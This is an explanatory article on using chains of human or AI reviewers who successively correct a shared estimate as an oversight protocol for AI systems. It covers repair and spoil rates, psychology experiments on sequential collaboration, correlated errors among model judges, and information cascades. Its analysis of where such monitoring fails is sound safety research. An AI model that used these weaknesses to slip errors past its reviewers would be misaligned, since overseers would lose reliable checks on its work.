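# Sequential correction of a shared estimate as an oversight protocol for AI systems

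## How a chain of corrections works and how it could oversee AI

In sequential correction, several people or AI models reach one judgment by taking turns reviewing a shared estimate. Each reviewer sees the current value, keeps or changes it, and passes it on. The reviewers, in their order, form a chain. A chain could serve as an oversight protocol, meaning a fixed procedure for checking what an AI system does.

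An AI system reports that a piece of software has no security flaw. A first assessment puts the probability that this answer is correct at 0.70. Five reviewers then take turns. The first finds no problem and leaves the estimate unchanged. The second cannot reproduce one of the system's checks and lowers the estimate to 0.45. The third reruns the check successfully and raises the estimate to 0.80. The fourth keeps it there, and the fifth, who knows this kind of software well, raises it to 0.85. If the developer accepts every answer that ends above 0.75, this one is accepted. The developer could also use 0.85 as the reward for the answer during training, so that the system learns to produce more answers like it. Both uses depend only on the final estimate, so the procedure is worth the effort only if that estimate tends to be more accurate than the first.

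### Why one reviewer may not be enough

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how weaker but trusted judges can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, count humans, smaller models and groups of imperfect evaluators among such judges. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, dealt partly with learning agents that may try out too many actions for people to check, or act too fast for people to judge. A 2022 definition instead concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

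The volume of AI output is already a practical difficulty for oversight. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses the separate problem of tasks that are beyond any single expert. Checking an answer about a drug trial, for example, may take both a pharmacologist and a statistician, and a chain lets each of them correct the part they understand.

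A mistake in the estimate does more harm when the estimate is used to train the system than when it is used to judge a single finished answer, because a wrong reward teaches the system to give more bad answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of giving accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to verify directly.

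### Pooling, discussion and debate

The simplest alternative to a chain is independent pooling. The same five reviewers judge the answer without seeing one another's numbers, and the developer takes the average or the majority vote. Errors in opposite directions then cancel. All five can also work at the same time, while reviewers in a chain have to work one after another.

The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes, and AI judges often make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their verdicts were compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with an average error correlation of φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k −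 1)φ) independent judges, which is about 2.2 for this panel. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best single member on 71.8%.

Averaging also gives every judge the same weight, including those who know nothing about the question. In a chain, each reviewer either replaces the current estimate or leaves it unchanged, so influence goes to those who choose to change it. This helps if the reviewers who make changes are the ones who know about the question.

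Other arrangements let reviewers respond to each other but keep more than one judgment. Members of a Delphi panel revise their own estimates over several rounds after seeing anonymous feedback from the group, and in debate two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Letting reviewers influence each other does not always reduce accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of AI models rated 100 papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS, first separately and then by deliberating until they agreed. The agreed ratings matched the conference's decisions better than the average of the separate ones. A chain is more restricted because reviewers share a single estimate, and whoever holds it can overwrite everything earlier reviewers contributed.

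### The choices a designer has to make

Psychologists have studied such chains in people. Mayer and Heck (2025), in *Modeling dependent group judgments*, call the process sequential collaboration and describe experiments with chains of four or six participants, who gave numerical answers to general-knowledge questions or located cities. Each participant saw only the most recent judgment, did not know their position in the chain, and either kept the judgment or replaced it. An AI developer could change any of these features of the design.

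A designer must choose how much each reviewer sees. Someone who sees only "0.80" cannot tell whether it is one person's guess or a figure that four people have examined and kept. Showing the whole history would settle that, but it could lead reviewers to treat the four judgments as separate evidence although three of them partly copy the first, a mistake called redundancy neglect. A designer might also show who made the last judgment, but that seems to matter little, at least for people. *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* found no detectable effect of such information in its first four studies and a small one in the fifth, which displayed the previous person's expertise.

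People with nothing to add can opt out by leaving the estimate as it is, which keeps them from making it worse. Mayer and Heck suggest that opting out may be important for steady improvement along the chain. But it also makes the record harder to interpret, because a reviewer who left the estimate unchanged may have checked it and agreed, or may have hardly looked at it.

A developer who worries about the second possibility can ask reviewers to write down a private judgment before they see the shared one. This takes more effort per turn, but it limits anchoring, in which a number reviewers have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. It also produces independent judgments to compare with the chain's result. There is little direct evidence on how much it would help here. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers have extensively studied people's tendencies to favour what they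 already believe and to trust automated advice when they work with computers in other settings, but have rarely studied these tendencies in scalable oversight.

The order matters because nobody corrects the last reviewer. If a model goes last, it can overwrite a human's correction. A human who goes last has the final say over the verdict, but is also exposed to a number that several AI models may have endorsed.

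The accuracy of a chain may also depend on how its reviewers are rewarded. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) is a theoretical study of people who choose one after another and can see earlier choices. If each person's reward depends only on being right, rational people use others' choices as information, and their choices become correlated. A scheme that gives a larger reward for a correct choice that few others have made restores independent choices, which restores the group's accuracy. Rewarding each reviewer only for being right may therefore be a poor way to make the chain accurate.

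### Repair and spoil rates

Whatever the rules, two probabilities determine whether a reviewer's turn helps on average. The repair rate, r, is the probability that a reviewer who sees a wrong estimate makes it right. The spoil rate, c, is the probability that a reviewer who sees a right estimate makes it wrong. One workable convention is to count an estimate such as 0.70 as wrong if it lies on the wrong side of the developer's threshold, so that a bad answer would pass or a good one would fail.

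Let e be the share of estimates that are wrong before a turn. Of these, a fraction 1 − r stay wrong. Of the 1 − e that are right, a fraction c become wrong. The error after the turn is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)c.

If many reviewers with the same rates work in sequence, the share of wrong estimates, e, settles where the share repaired each turn, er, equals the share newly spoiled, (1 − e)c. The long-run error is therefore c/(c + r). Each turn multiplies the gap between the current error and that level by 1 − r − c. The table shows two chains that both start with 30% of estimates wrong.

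| Turns completed | Error with r = 0.40, c = 0.05 | Error with r = 0.20, c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.345 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.374 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.393 |
| 4 | 0.128 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 0.121 | 0.414 |
| Long run | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The reviewers in the right-hand column increase the error, even though each is more likely to repair a wrong estimate than to spoil a right one. Out of 100 estimates, 30 start wrong and 70 start right, so the first reviewer repairs 6 and spoils 10.5 on average. A turn lowers the error rate e only if the ratio of the repair rate to the spoiling rate, r/c, exceeds (1 − e)/e, which is 2.33 here.

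That requirement rises steeply as the AI system gets better. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that when 95% of the initial answers are right, the repair rate has to be 19 times the spoil rate for accuracy to stay the same. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes the same effect in models that already answer most questions correctly. Reviewers who improve a mediocre system's output can therefore make a strong system's output worse, even if they repair and spoil answers at the same rates.

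The rates at which models repair wrong answers and spoil right ones can differ greatly depending on which of two models reviews the other's work. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, and then had each solve them again with the other's worked solution in view. Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852. The set-up is not quite a chain, since each model saw the other's solution instead of its own earlier answer. The results still show why a model has no single repair rate, since the rate also depends on the material it is given and the kind of task.

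### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula assumes that r and c stay constant from turn to turn. It also assumes that a reviewer's response depends on whether the current estimate is right, not on how it came about. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes both assumptions in an equivalent model of a single language model that revises its own answers and sees only the latest one. For Llama3-8B, the two rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds. Accuracy also ended at the same level whether the researchers set the starting accuracy at 0% or 100%.

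This last result bears on the dispute about early errors, because it means that the effect of a bad start fades if the rates are constant and the chain has no memory. With r = 0.40 and c = 0.05, only 5% of the initial distance from the long-run level remains after five turns. If early errors do persist in real chains, either the repair rate is low or the assumptions fail, for instance because reviewers become less willing to change a value that has survived several turns.

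The assumptions seem to fail in other ways too. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes of revision by language models and found almost no gain after the first. With constant rates, the gains should shrink gradually unless r + c is close to 1. A plausible explanation is that the first pass repairs the easy errors and leaves the harder ones, which lowers the average repair rate.

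Reviewers also differ from one another. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) follows 100 reading-comprehension questions through successive revisions by models of two sizes. The first revision added errors, the next removed some of them, and the last undid that improvement. Only a handful of answers changed, too few to establish a trend, but if every reviewer had the same pair of rates, like those in the table, the error would move in only one direction.

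### The floor set by shared errors

Reviewers who share the same training, sources or blind spots may all miss the same errors. More turns don't repair these errors, so if a share s of answers contains one, the long-run error becomes s + (1 − s)c/(c + r). If s is 0.05 and the better pair of rates from the table applies to the other answers, the error tends to 0.156 instead of 0.111. Even if reviewers never spoiled a right estimate, the error would still tend to 0.05.

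A value of that size is realistic for AI reviewers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Kohli found a similar share in the panel of nine judges, who were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. No vote or other procedure that selects one of the models' answers can score above 94.8% on Chen's problems. A chain could in principle exceed this limit, since seeing someone else's attempt may lead a reviewer to an answer that nobody would have found alone.

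Checking whether reviewers agree does not reveal these cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all judges shifts their average without causing any disagreement. In a chain, such an error would look like several reviewers in a row leaving the estimate unchanged.

Mixing models from different developers is only a limited remedy for shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that the rate at which two judges accept the same false claim depends on each judge's error rate as well as on how far their errors coincide. If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when the first judge makes every error the second makes. In one of the paper's comparisons, pairing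 models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable.

### A pattern more than an established protocol

Researchers have studied the chain experimentally as a method of human group judgment since 2022, under the name "sequential collaboration". The University of Marburg's *Article on Sequential Collaboration published in the journal Decision* (2022) summarises the first systematic study, which used Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap as everyday examples.

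It is less established in AI oversight. The protocols that Overman and Bayati survey include debate, iterated amplification (splitting a hard evaluation into parts that people can judge) and weak-to-strong training (using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model), but none in which a chain of reviewers corrects one shared estimate. The closest proposal is market making, which rewards a model for predicting the judgment a human will eventually reach. Even the better-known protocols have no documented production use at a frontier AI lab, according to Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank debate against its main rivals for use with working agents.

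Serial review is common. Gorbett and colleagues describe one language model checking another's output as a default oversight tool, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who sees no choice but to have a second copy of a model read what the first has produced. To turn this practice into a protocol, developers would need to specify who reviews, in what order, what each reviewer sees and what happens to the final estimate. They would then need to measure how often reviewers improve the estimate and how often they make it worse.

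People disagree about what those measurements would show. One view is that successive reviewers correct errors, because those who know more change the estimate and those who know less leave it alone. Another is that early errors persist and grow, because early opinions can disproportionately influence later ones. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) considers this risk particularly acute when people decide in sequence. A third view is that the same chain may move towards the truth or away from it, depending on what its reviewers gain by changing the estimate.

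## The case that successive reviewers correct errors

The psychologists Maren Mayer and Daniel Heck and their colleagues think that successive reviewers correct errors because they choose when to change an estimate. Someone who knows the subject notices more errors in an estimate and replaces it more often, while someone who knows little tends to pass it on unchanged. Mayer, Broß and Heck (2023), in *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration*, call the result an implicit weighting of judgments by expertise.

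Giving more weight to knowledgeable people usually improves a group's estimate, but somebody first has to find out who they are. An organiser can test everyone beforehand, ask them how much they know, or work it out statistically from their answers. A chain of reviewers doesn't require this step, which may help to explain why Wikipedia, which lets almost anyone overwrite the latest version, is as accurate as it is. This is also what makes a chain attractive for AI oversight. In the earlier software example, the developer did not have to know in advance that the fifth reviewer was the specialist.

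### Chains of four and six people

In *Sequential collaboration*, Mayer and Heck (2022) tested the idea in three online experiments. In the first, 303 German students answered 65 hard questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Of the students, 155 worked alone and the other 148 formed 37 chains of four. The second experiment used chains of six. In the third, chains of four placed 57 European cities on maps.

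The estimates became more accurate along the chain in all three experiments. Later participants also changed them less often and by smaller amounts, although each of these trends was statistically significant in only two experiments. This is what one would expect if those participants were seeing better estimates and recognising them as better.

It is less clear that chains beat averaging. *Expertise-Weighing of Judgments in Wisdom of Crowds* (Mayer, 2022) reports that the chains' final estimates beat the average of the same number of independent judgments in two of the three experiments. When Mayer and Heck tried other ways of combining the answers, the two methods performed about equally well. These results suggest that a short chain does about as well as averaging and sometimes better.

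Implicit weighting also seems to capture only part of the benefit of expertise. On the city task, which used maps 800 pixels wide, the chains improved on simple averaging by 7.22 pixels. A statistical method that estimates each person's competence from their independent answers, and weights those answers by it, improved on simple averaging by 12.35 pixels. The comparison is rough, because the statistical method drew on 228 people and each chain had only four. Still, a developer who can collect many independent judgments from the same reviewers may do better by weighting reviewers by estimated competence than by putting them in a chain.

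### Do people who know more change more?

The 2022 experiments did not show who made the improvements. To find out, Mayer and colleagues gave 281 people a version of the city task. Participants first placed 17 cities without help, to measure how much they knew. They then saw 40 more cities, each with a mark that they believed came from an earlier participant. The researchers had placed the marks themselves, either in the right place or 40, 80 or 120 pixels away.

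Participants one standard deviation above the average in knowledge had about 1.9 times the odds of changing a mark as those at the average, and the gap widened as the marks got worse. More knowledgeable participants also improved the marks they moved by about 15.5 pixels more. Among all the marks that people moved, improvement rose by about 32 pixels for each additional 40 pixels of planted error, so people removed most of the added error.

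Knowledgeable people may differ from others in more than their knowledge, so the next experiment used training to create expertise. In it, 119 people estimated the number of dots in pictures that contained between 100 and 599. A randomly chosen half learned to imagine a grid of nine boxes over the picture, count the dots in one typical box and multiply by nine. The others read an essay about the importance of accurate judgments. On pictures without a planted answer, the trained group's estimates were off by 19.6% on average and the untrained group's by 35.8%.

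Both groups then saw planted numbers that were either correct or wrong by 35% or 70% in either direction. The trained participants had about 1.8 times the odds of changing a number and made larger improvements when they did. They also seemed to distinguish good numbers from bad ones more sharply, but the confidence interval for that difference just included zero. The evidence that experts make more changes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are better at choosing what to change.

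A third experiment, with 457 people, put trained and untrained participants into chains of two. The first person saw a planted number, and the second saw the number the first left. Trained people in second place changed untrained people's numbers more often than other trained people's. Untrained people in second place made no such distinction, and they tended to make trained people's numbers worse. The final estimates were best after two trained people and worst after two untrained people. Mixed chains did better when the trained person came last.

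This result matters for the order of reviewers. A less able successor can undo the good work of an expert at the start, while an expert at the end can still repair earlier errors. If a developer knows who the best reviewer is, that person or model should go last. A developer can also run the chain without knowing who the experts are, but a random order will often put them too early.

Two experiments in *Opting out in computer-supported sequential collaboration* (Mayer, Heck and Kimmerle, 2025) separated the benefit of being able to abstain from the benefit of working in sequence, which earlier experiments could not do. Participants in ordinary chains, who could keep the value they saw, gave the most accurate judgments. Those who saw a previous value but had to enter their own were less accurate, and those who worked independently were least accurate. Seeing an earlier judgment therefore improved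 accuracy even when participants had to enter their own, and the option to keep it improved accuracy further.

A forced answer is not always a change, since people can repeat what they saw. In *Opting-out and forced answering in sequential collaboration and independent judgments*, a plan registered before any data were collected, Mayer and Heck (2022) therefore treated a new mark within 20 pixels of the old one as a decision to keep it. The plan called for chains of four and at least 800 participants. An AI developer who requires every reviewer to enter a number would need a similar rule to tell agreement from revision.

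### Experts alter correct answers too

In the city study and the first dot study, people with more expertise changed exactly correct answers more often than novices did. Mayer and colleagues had expected experts to recognise correct answers and leave them alone. If any departure from the correct value counts as an error, the experts had a higher spoil rate as well as a higher repair rate.

There are two plausible explanations. Participants had no reason to expect that a quarter of the marks on their maps would be perfect, and they may have thought the task called for changes. The counting trick is also only approximate. Someone who finds 41 dots in a typical box gets a total of 369, and may then change an accurate answer of 379 to match.

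Later results were more favourable to the experts. In the experiment with two-person chains, trained participants altered correct numbers less often than untrained ones. *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* found the same pattern in another dot experiment, with 85 students. In that paper's last experiment, all the marks came from one unusually accurate participant, and people with more knowledge moved them shorter distances than others did.

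Even where experts changed more of the correct answers, each change did less harm. An expert who lowers a correct probability from 0.85 to 0.82 makes it slightly worse, but it stays above a threshold of 0.75. When the shared estimate is a yes-or-no verdict, any change reverses it. The experiments with numbers and maps may therefore make chains look safer than they would be for verdicts such as "this code is secure".

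### A model of one turn

In a 2025 paper, Mayer and Heck turned the argument into a mathematical model. In the model, the values a reviewer considers plausible before seeing anyone else's answer follow a normal distribution centred on the truth, T, with a standard deviation of D × E. D is the difficulty of the question. E lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for reviewers with more expertise, who consider a narrower range of values plausible.

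The reviewer then compares the shown value, y, with this distribution and changes it with probability

P = G + (1 − G) × 4 × [Φ((y − T)/(D × E)) − ½]².

G is the reviewer's tendency to make a change regardless of the value shown, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the shown value is at the centre of the distribution, Φ equals ½, the bracket is zero and P equals G. Far from the centre, the bracket approaches ½ in size, so four times its square approaches 1, and so does the probability that the reviewer makes a change. The same error of two units looks much more suspicious to an expert with a narrow distribution than to a novice with a wide one.

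A reviewer who decides to change the value draws a new one from a second normal distribution. Because of anchoring, this distribution is centred on T + E × (y − T) rather than on T. An expert, with E near 0, moves almost all the way to the truth, while a novice, with E near 1, stays close to the value shown. Mayer and Heck have some grounds for including anchoring, since they cite a reanalysis of their 2022 data by Rebholz and colleagues in which people relied heavily on the value they saw.

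The second distribution is also narrower than the first. Its standard deviation is R × D × E, where R is less than 1 because a previous answer gives the reviewer some idea of what size is reasonable. The paper cites an earlier experiment on group judgments, in which people who had learned the length of the Nile made fewer extreme guesses about the length of the Mississippi. So the shown value makes wild new errors less likely, although it also pulls a reviewer towards an old error.

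Suppose the truth is 0, the difficulty is 3 and the shown value is 2. Both reviewers have a base tendency of 0.27 to make changes, and R is 0.4, the value in Mayer and Heck's main simulation.

| | Expert (E = 0.3) | Novice (E = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of plausible values before seeing the estimate | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Probability of changing the shown value | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Mean of the new value | 0.6 | 1.6 |
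| Spread of the new value | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Chance that a new value is further from the truth than the old one | under 0.1% | 34% |
| Mean estimate after the turn, changed or not | 0.65 | 1.79 |

The expert almost always changes the estimate and removes most of the error. The novice leaves the estimate alone nearly half the time, which limits the harm, because a third of the novice's changes would make it worse. The expert therefore has far more influence on the estimate, even though nobody has told either reviewer who the expert is. This effect is implicit weighting.

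Mayer and Heck report that experts in their simulation altered correct judgments more often than novices, as in the first experiments. By the model's formula, the expert and the novice each change an exactly correct value with a probability of 0.27. When the shown value is 0.3, a near miss, the probability is 0.32 for the expert and 0.28 for the novice. Simulated estimates are hardly ever exactly right, so near misses probably explain why the simulated experts altered correct judgments more often.

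One should not give much weight to the model's fit with the earlier experiments, because Mayer and Heck built the model after seeing those data and chose its parameters to resemble the studies. They also gave every reviewer a distribution centred on the truth, a generous assumption that rules out the possibility that reviewers are wrong in the same direction.

### Why a long chain stops improving

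A prediction made before the data were collected is a better test. The model implies that chains should have their greatest advantage over averaging in small groups and lose it as groups grow. Mayer and Heck registered this prediction and tested it on the city task with 703 people. Of these, 540 formed 27 chains of twenty, and the other 163 worked independently.

With six contributors, the chains' estimates were 12.2 pixels closer to the right place than the averages of independent judgments (p = .023). With twenty, the chains were still 6.3 pixels closer, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = .150). Chains of twenty may well have kept a small advantage over averaging. Most of the improvement came early in the chain.

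The levelling off happens because each new guess replaces the one before it, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel as they do in an average. Even an exactly correct guess lasts only until someone changes it.

In a simplified version of the model, every reviewer has E = 0.5, D is 3, R is 0.4, and nobody opts out. Each turn halves the inherited error and adds a new random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard deviation of the estimate around the truth then settles at 0.6/√(1 − 0.25), or about 0.69, however many reviewers follow. The average of n independent judgments from the same people has a standard deviation of 1.5/√n, which is below 0.69 with five people and about 0.34 with twenty. Opting out and differences in expertise can lower the chain's standard deviation, but they don't make it fall towards zero as more people take part.

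Preliminary results for chains of twenty in Mayer's thesis are consistent with this account. People changed the estimate about as often late in the chain as early on. The average size of a change fell over the first three steps and then stayed at around 50 pixels, and accuracy hardly improved after the tenth person. Late in the chain, participants were evidently still making some good estimates worse and some bad ones better, as in the earlier calculation with repair and spoil rates.

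Averaging may not have pulled ahead on the maps because people tend to place cities near a coast or border too far towards the middle of the country. Averaging more judgments does not remove errors that lean in the same direction. In Mayer and Heck's simulations, averaging overtook long chains when judgments were symmetrical around the truth, but chains stayed ahead when judgments were skewed and experts' judgments were less skewed than novices'.

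The advantage of chains over averaging reverses if everyone's estimates are centred on the wrong value. Mayer and Heck simulated this by moving the centre from the true value T to T + B × E, which biased everyone, novices more than experts. Chains then did worse than averaging, and the gap grew with the bias.

Anchoring is responsible. Suppose that B is 0.6, that every reviewer has E = 0.5, and that each reviewer's own bias adds to the pull of the shown value. Working alone, each reviewer would be 0.3 too high on average, and so would the mean of a thousand independent judgments. In the chain, each reviewer after the first adds a bias of 0.3 to half of the previous reviewer's error. The average error therefore climbs toward 0.6, where adding 0.3 to half of the error leaves it unchanged, and this is twice the error that averaging independent judgments would give.

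A skewed distribution favours the chain and a shifted one does not, although both give people the wrong answer on average. One difference is that the bias from skewness disappears faster with expertise, and a chain needs some reviewers who are nearly free of the common error. With the settings that Mayer and Heck used to compare the two cases, a complete novice has a bias of about 0.6 in both. For an expert with E = 0.3, the bias from skewness is only about 0.05, while the bias from a shifted centre is still 0.18.

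Mayer and Heck do not expect such large shifts in experiments like theirs, and their data looked more like the skewed case. Such shifts are harder to dismiss for AI reviewers, because models often make the same mistakes. In the simple arithmetic, the chain's error cannot fall below the error that all reviewers share. If the reviewers are also anchored by each other's numbers, the chain can end up further from the truth than any of them would have been alone.

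### Putting things in order

An older study shows the same mix of gains and limits on a more complicated task. In *The Wisdom of Crowds with Communication*, Miller and Steyvers (2011) gave 172 students 17 questions, each of which involved putting ten items in order, such as US presidents by term of office or rivers by length. Each student answered about half of the questions from a random starting order and the rest from the order the previous student had left.

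The researchers counted how many of the 45 possible pairs were in the wrong order. Guessing would give about 22.5.

| | Average errors in working alone | Average errors in chains |
|---|---|---|
| One person's list | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| All lists pooled | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Last person's list | – | 7.1 |

People clearly did better after seeing someone else's list, and the last list in a chain was on average slightly better than the pooled lists of people who had worked alone. Part of the individual gain could come from practice, since everyone did the independent questions first. But there are also signs of real correction. In the presidents chain, errors fell from nine to two between the 76th and the 80th person, as one student after another moved a name closer to its correct place.

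However, the final order matched the best order in its chain only once. For several questions, someone in the chain produced a perfect order, but the final order was never perfect. The last reviewer's answer depends partly on luck. Pooling all the lists from the chains gave a better result than using only the last ones, which suggests that a developer should keep every version of a shared estimate and consider combining them.

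Chains helped little where the students lacked the knowledge or disagreed about the right order. On the populations of world cities, people alone made 19 errors on average, not far from guessing, and people in chains made 18. On the release dates of books, some students seem to have used the film's date for books that had also become films. Students who disagreed about the right order kept undoing each other's work.

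### What reviewers know about the earlier turns

The first four experiments in *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* varied the previous editor's expertise, gender, social status and membership of an arbitrary group. They found no effect of showing who made the last edit.

In the fifth experiment, with 878 people, the researchers made the information much harder to ignore. Participants read about a single predecessor, either a geography student with a high score on the task or a mathematics student with an average one, and had to answer questions about the description before going on. Both groups then saw the same marks. Participants changed 50.6% of the marks supposedly made by the geography student and 63.3% of those supposedly made by the mathematics student. The size of the changes differed between the groups by only about 4.5 pixels, less than the width of the dot on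 the map.

The paper concludes that chains are fairly robust to such information. That seems right for the size of the changes people made, but the difference in how often they made any change is harder to call negligible. A label alone led people to leave about one more mark in eight untouched. This difference may matter more for an overseer who has to decide whether to question an AI system's answer at all.

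Information about the estimate's history has a more consistent effect. In *Information on judgment invariance influences contributors' opting-in behavior in sequential collaboration*, Fischer, Mayer and Kimmerle (2026) told people how many times in a row the current judgment had been left unchanged. The longer it had stood, the less often they changed it and the smaller their changes were. Expertise did not reliably protect against this. Experts were less affected in the first experiment, but only partly so in the second. In the third, the pattern reversed, possibly because participants had not taken the task seriously.

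The case that chains correct errors depends on reviewers judging the estimate on its merits. If reviewers trust an estimate more just because earlier reviewers left it unchanged, a few early reviewers who didn't look closely can discourage a later one from doing so. Hiding the estimate's history from reviewers is a simple precaution, and most of the successful experiments took it.

### What correction depends on

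Implicit weighting works only if reviewers differ in expertise. In Mayer and Heck's model, the chain's advantage over averaging shrinks as reviewers become more alike, because it then no longer matters much who revises the estimate and who abstains. Several copies of one AI model, given the same information, would be nearly alike. Differences between reviewers are also not enough if none of them knows the answer. When Mayer made the city task harder in a preliminary study, chains and independent judgments were equally accurate, whether or not people could opt out.

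Reviewers also have to judge their own knowledge accurately. In the 2023 city study, how well participants said they knew the locations of European cities correlated at 0.43 with how well they placed them. This is some evidence that people can judge their own knowledge, at least on maps, but a correlation of that size still allows for many people who are confident and wrong. Mayer notes that people with little expertise may overestimate it, and they would then make changes when they should abstain.

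Reviewers who judge their own knowledge accurately may still be better at spotting an error than at correcting it. In Mayer's example, somebody has put a mark for Rome near Milan, and a reviewer is quite sure that it is wrong without knowing exactly where Rome is. The reviewer is right to step in, but the new mark may not be very good. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI system's work may find a flaw in the argument without being able to say how likely the conclusion still is. Letting reviewers record an objection separately from a new estimate would help.

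Finally, reviewers must be able to recognise a right answer when someone else gives it. Psychologists call tasks with this property demonstrable, and Mayer and colleagues deliberately chose tasks of this kind. A person with the right knowledge or method can check the position of a city or the number of dots in a picture. Mayer and colleagues expect expertise to help less where the answer is more a matter of judgment, and they describe the evidence that chains are highly accurate as still sparse.

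Many questions in AI oversight are only partly demonstrable. A reviewer can check a failed test by rerunning it, but nobody can tell just by looking at an estimate of 0.80 that it should have been 0.65. A novice who receives an expert's correction as a bare number has little basis for deciding whether to keep it.

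## The case that early errors persist and grow

Reviewers can preserve an early error even if every one of them reasons correctly and wants to be right. Two economics papers from 1992 explain how. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who choose in turn between restaurants A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each has also received a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A.

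The second person works out that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels out their own tip for B, so they rely on the 51% odds in favor of A and go there as well. The second person would have gone to A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem. All 100 people end up at A, although the tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently arrived at the same idea in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an information cascade, each person rationally follows earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so later choices reveal nothing new. A cascade can form even when nobody is gullible or afraid of standing out.

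### How two matching verdicts start a cascade

Suppose that reviewers take turns judging whether a program is secure or insecure, and that the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Each reviewer inspects the program and finds evidence that points to the right verdict with probability p, which is more than one half. Their errors are independent. They see all earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and each gives the verdict that now seems more probable. In a tie, they follow their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses this version of the model to introduce a review of thirty years of research.

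The first reviewer can only follow their own evidence. Suppose it points to "secure", so they say "secure". If the second reviewer's evidence also points to "secure", they give the same answer. If it points to "insecure", the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second reviewer breaks the tie by saying "insecure". Either way, later reviewers can tell what both found.

If the first two reviewers both say "secure", a third who finds a problem has one piece of evidence against two and still says "secure". The fourth knows the third would have said "secure" whatever they found, so the fourth learns nothing from that verdict and is in the same position as the third, as is every later reviewer. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one verdict leads by two.

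The order of the evidence can decide the outcome. The chain settles on "secure" if the first two reviewers find signs of security and the next two find flaws, but on "insecure" if the same four findings come in the opposite order.

Once a cascade has started, the repair and spoil rates are both zero. The earlier calculation, in which the effect of a bad start fades over a few turns, no longer applies because it depends on these rates staying constant.

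### How often the cascade is wrong

Take the reviewers in pairs. Both are right with probability p², and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the next pair starts again from even odds. The chance W of a wrong cascade therefore satisfies

W = (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)W.

Since 1 − 2p(1 − p) equals p² + (1 − p)², the solution is

W = (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

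If p is 0.7, W is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. Only 42% of pairs disagree, so cascades start early. On average, about 3.4 reviewers use their own evidence before a cascade begins, and only 1.3% of chains still have no cascade after ten reviewers.

If 21 people with the same quality of evidence vote without seeing each other's verdicts, the majority is wrong only when at least 11 of them are wrong, which happens 2.6% of the time.

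| Chance that a reviewer's evidence is right | Error of one reviewer | Error of a long chain of verdicts | Error of a majority vote of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 30.8% | 17.4% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5.9% | 0.1% |

The chain improves on a single reviewer, but adding more reviewers soon stops helping. At p = 0.7, even a very long chain is only slightly better than five independent votes, which have an error rate of 16.3%.

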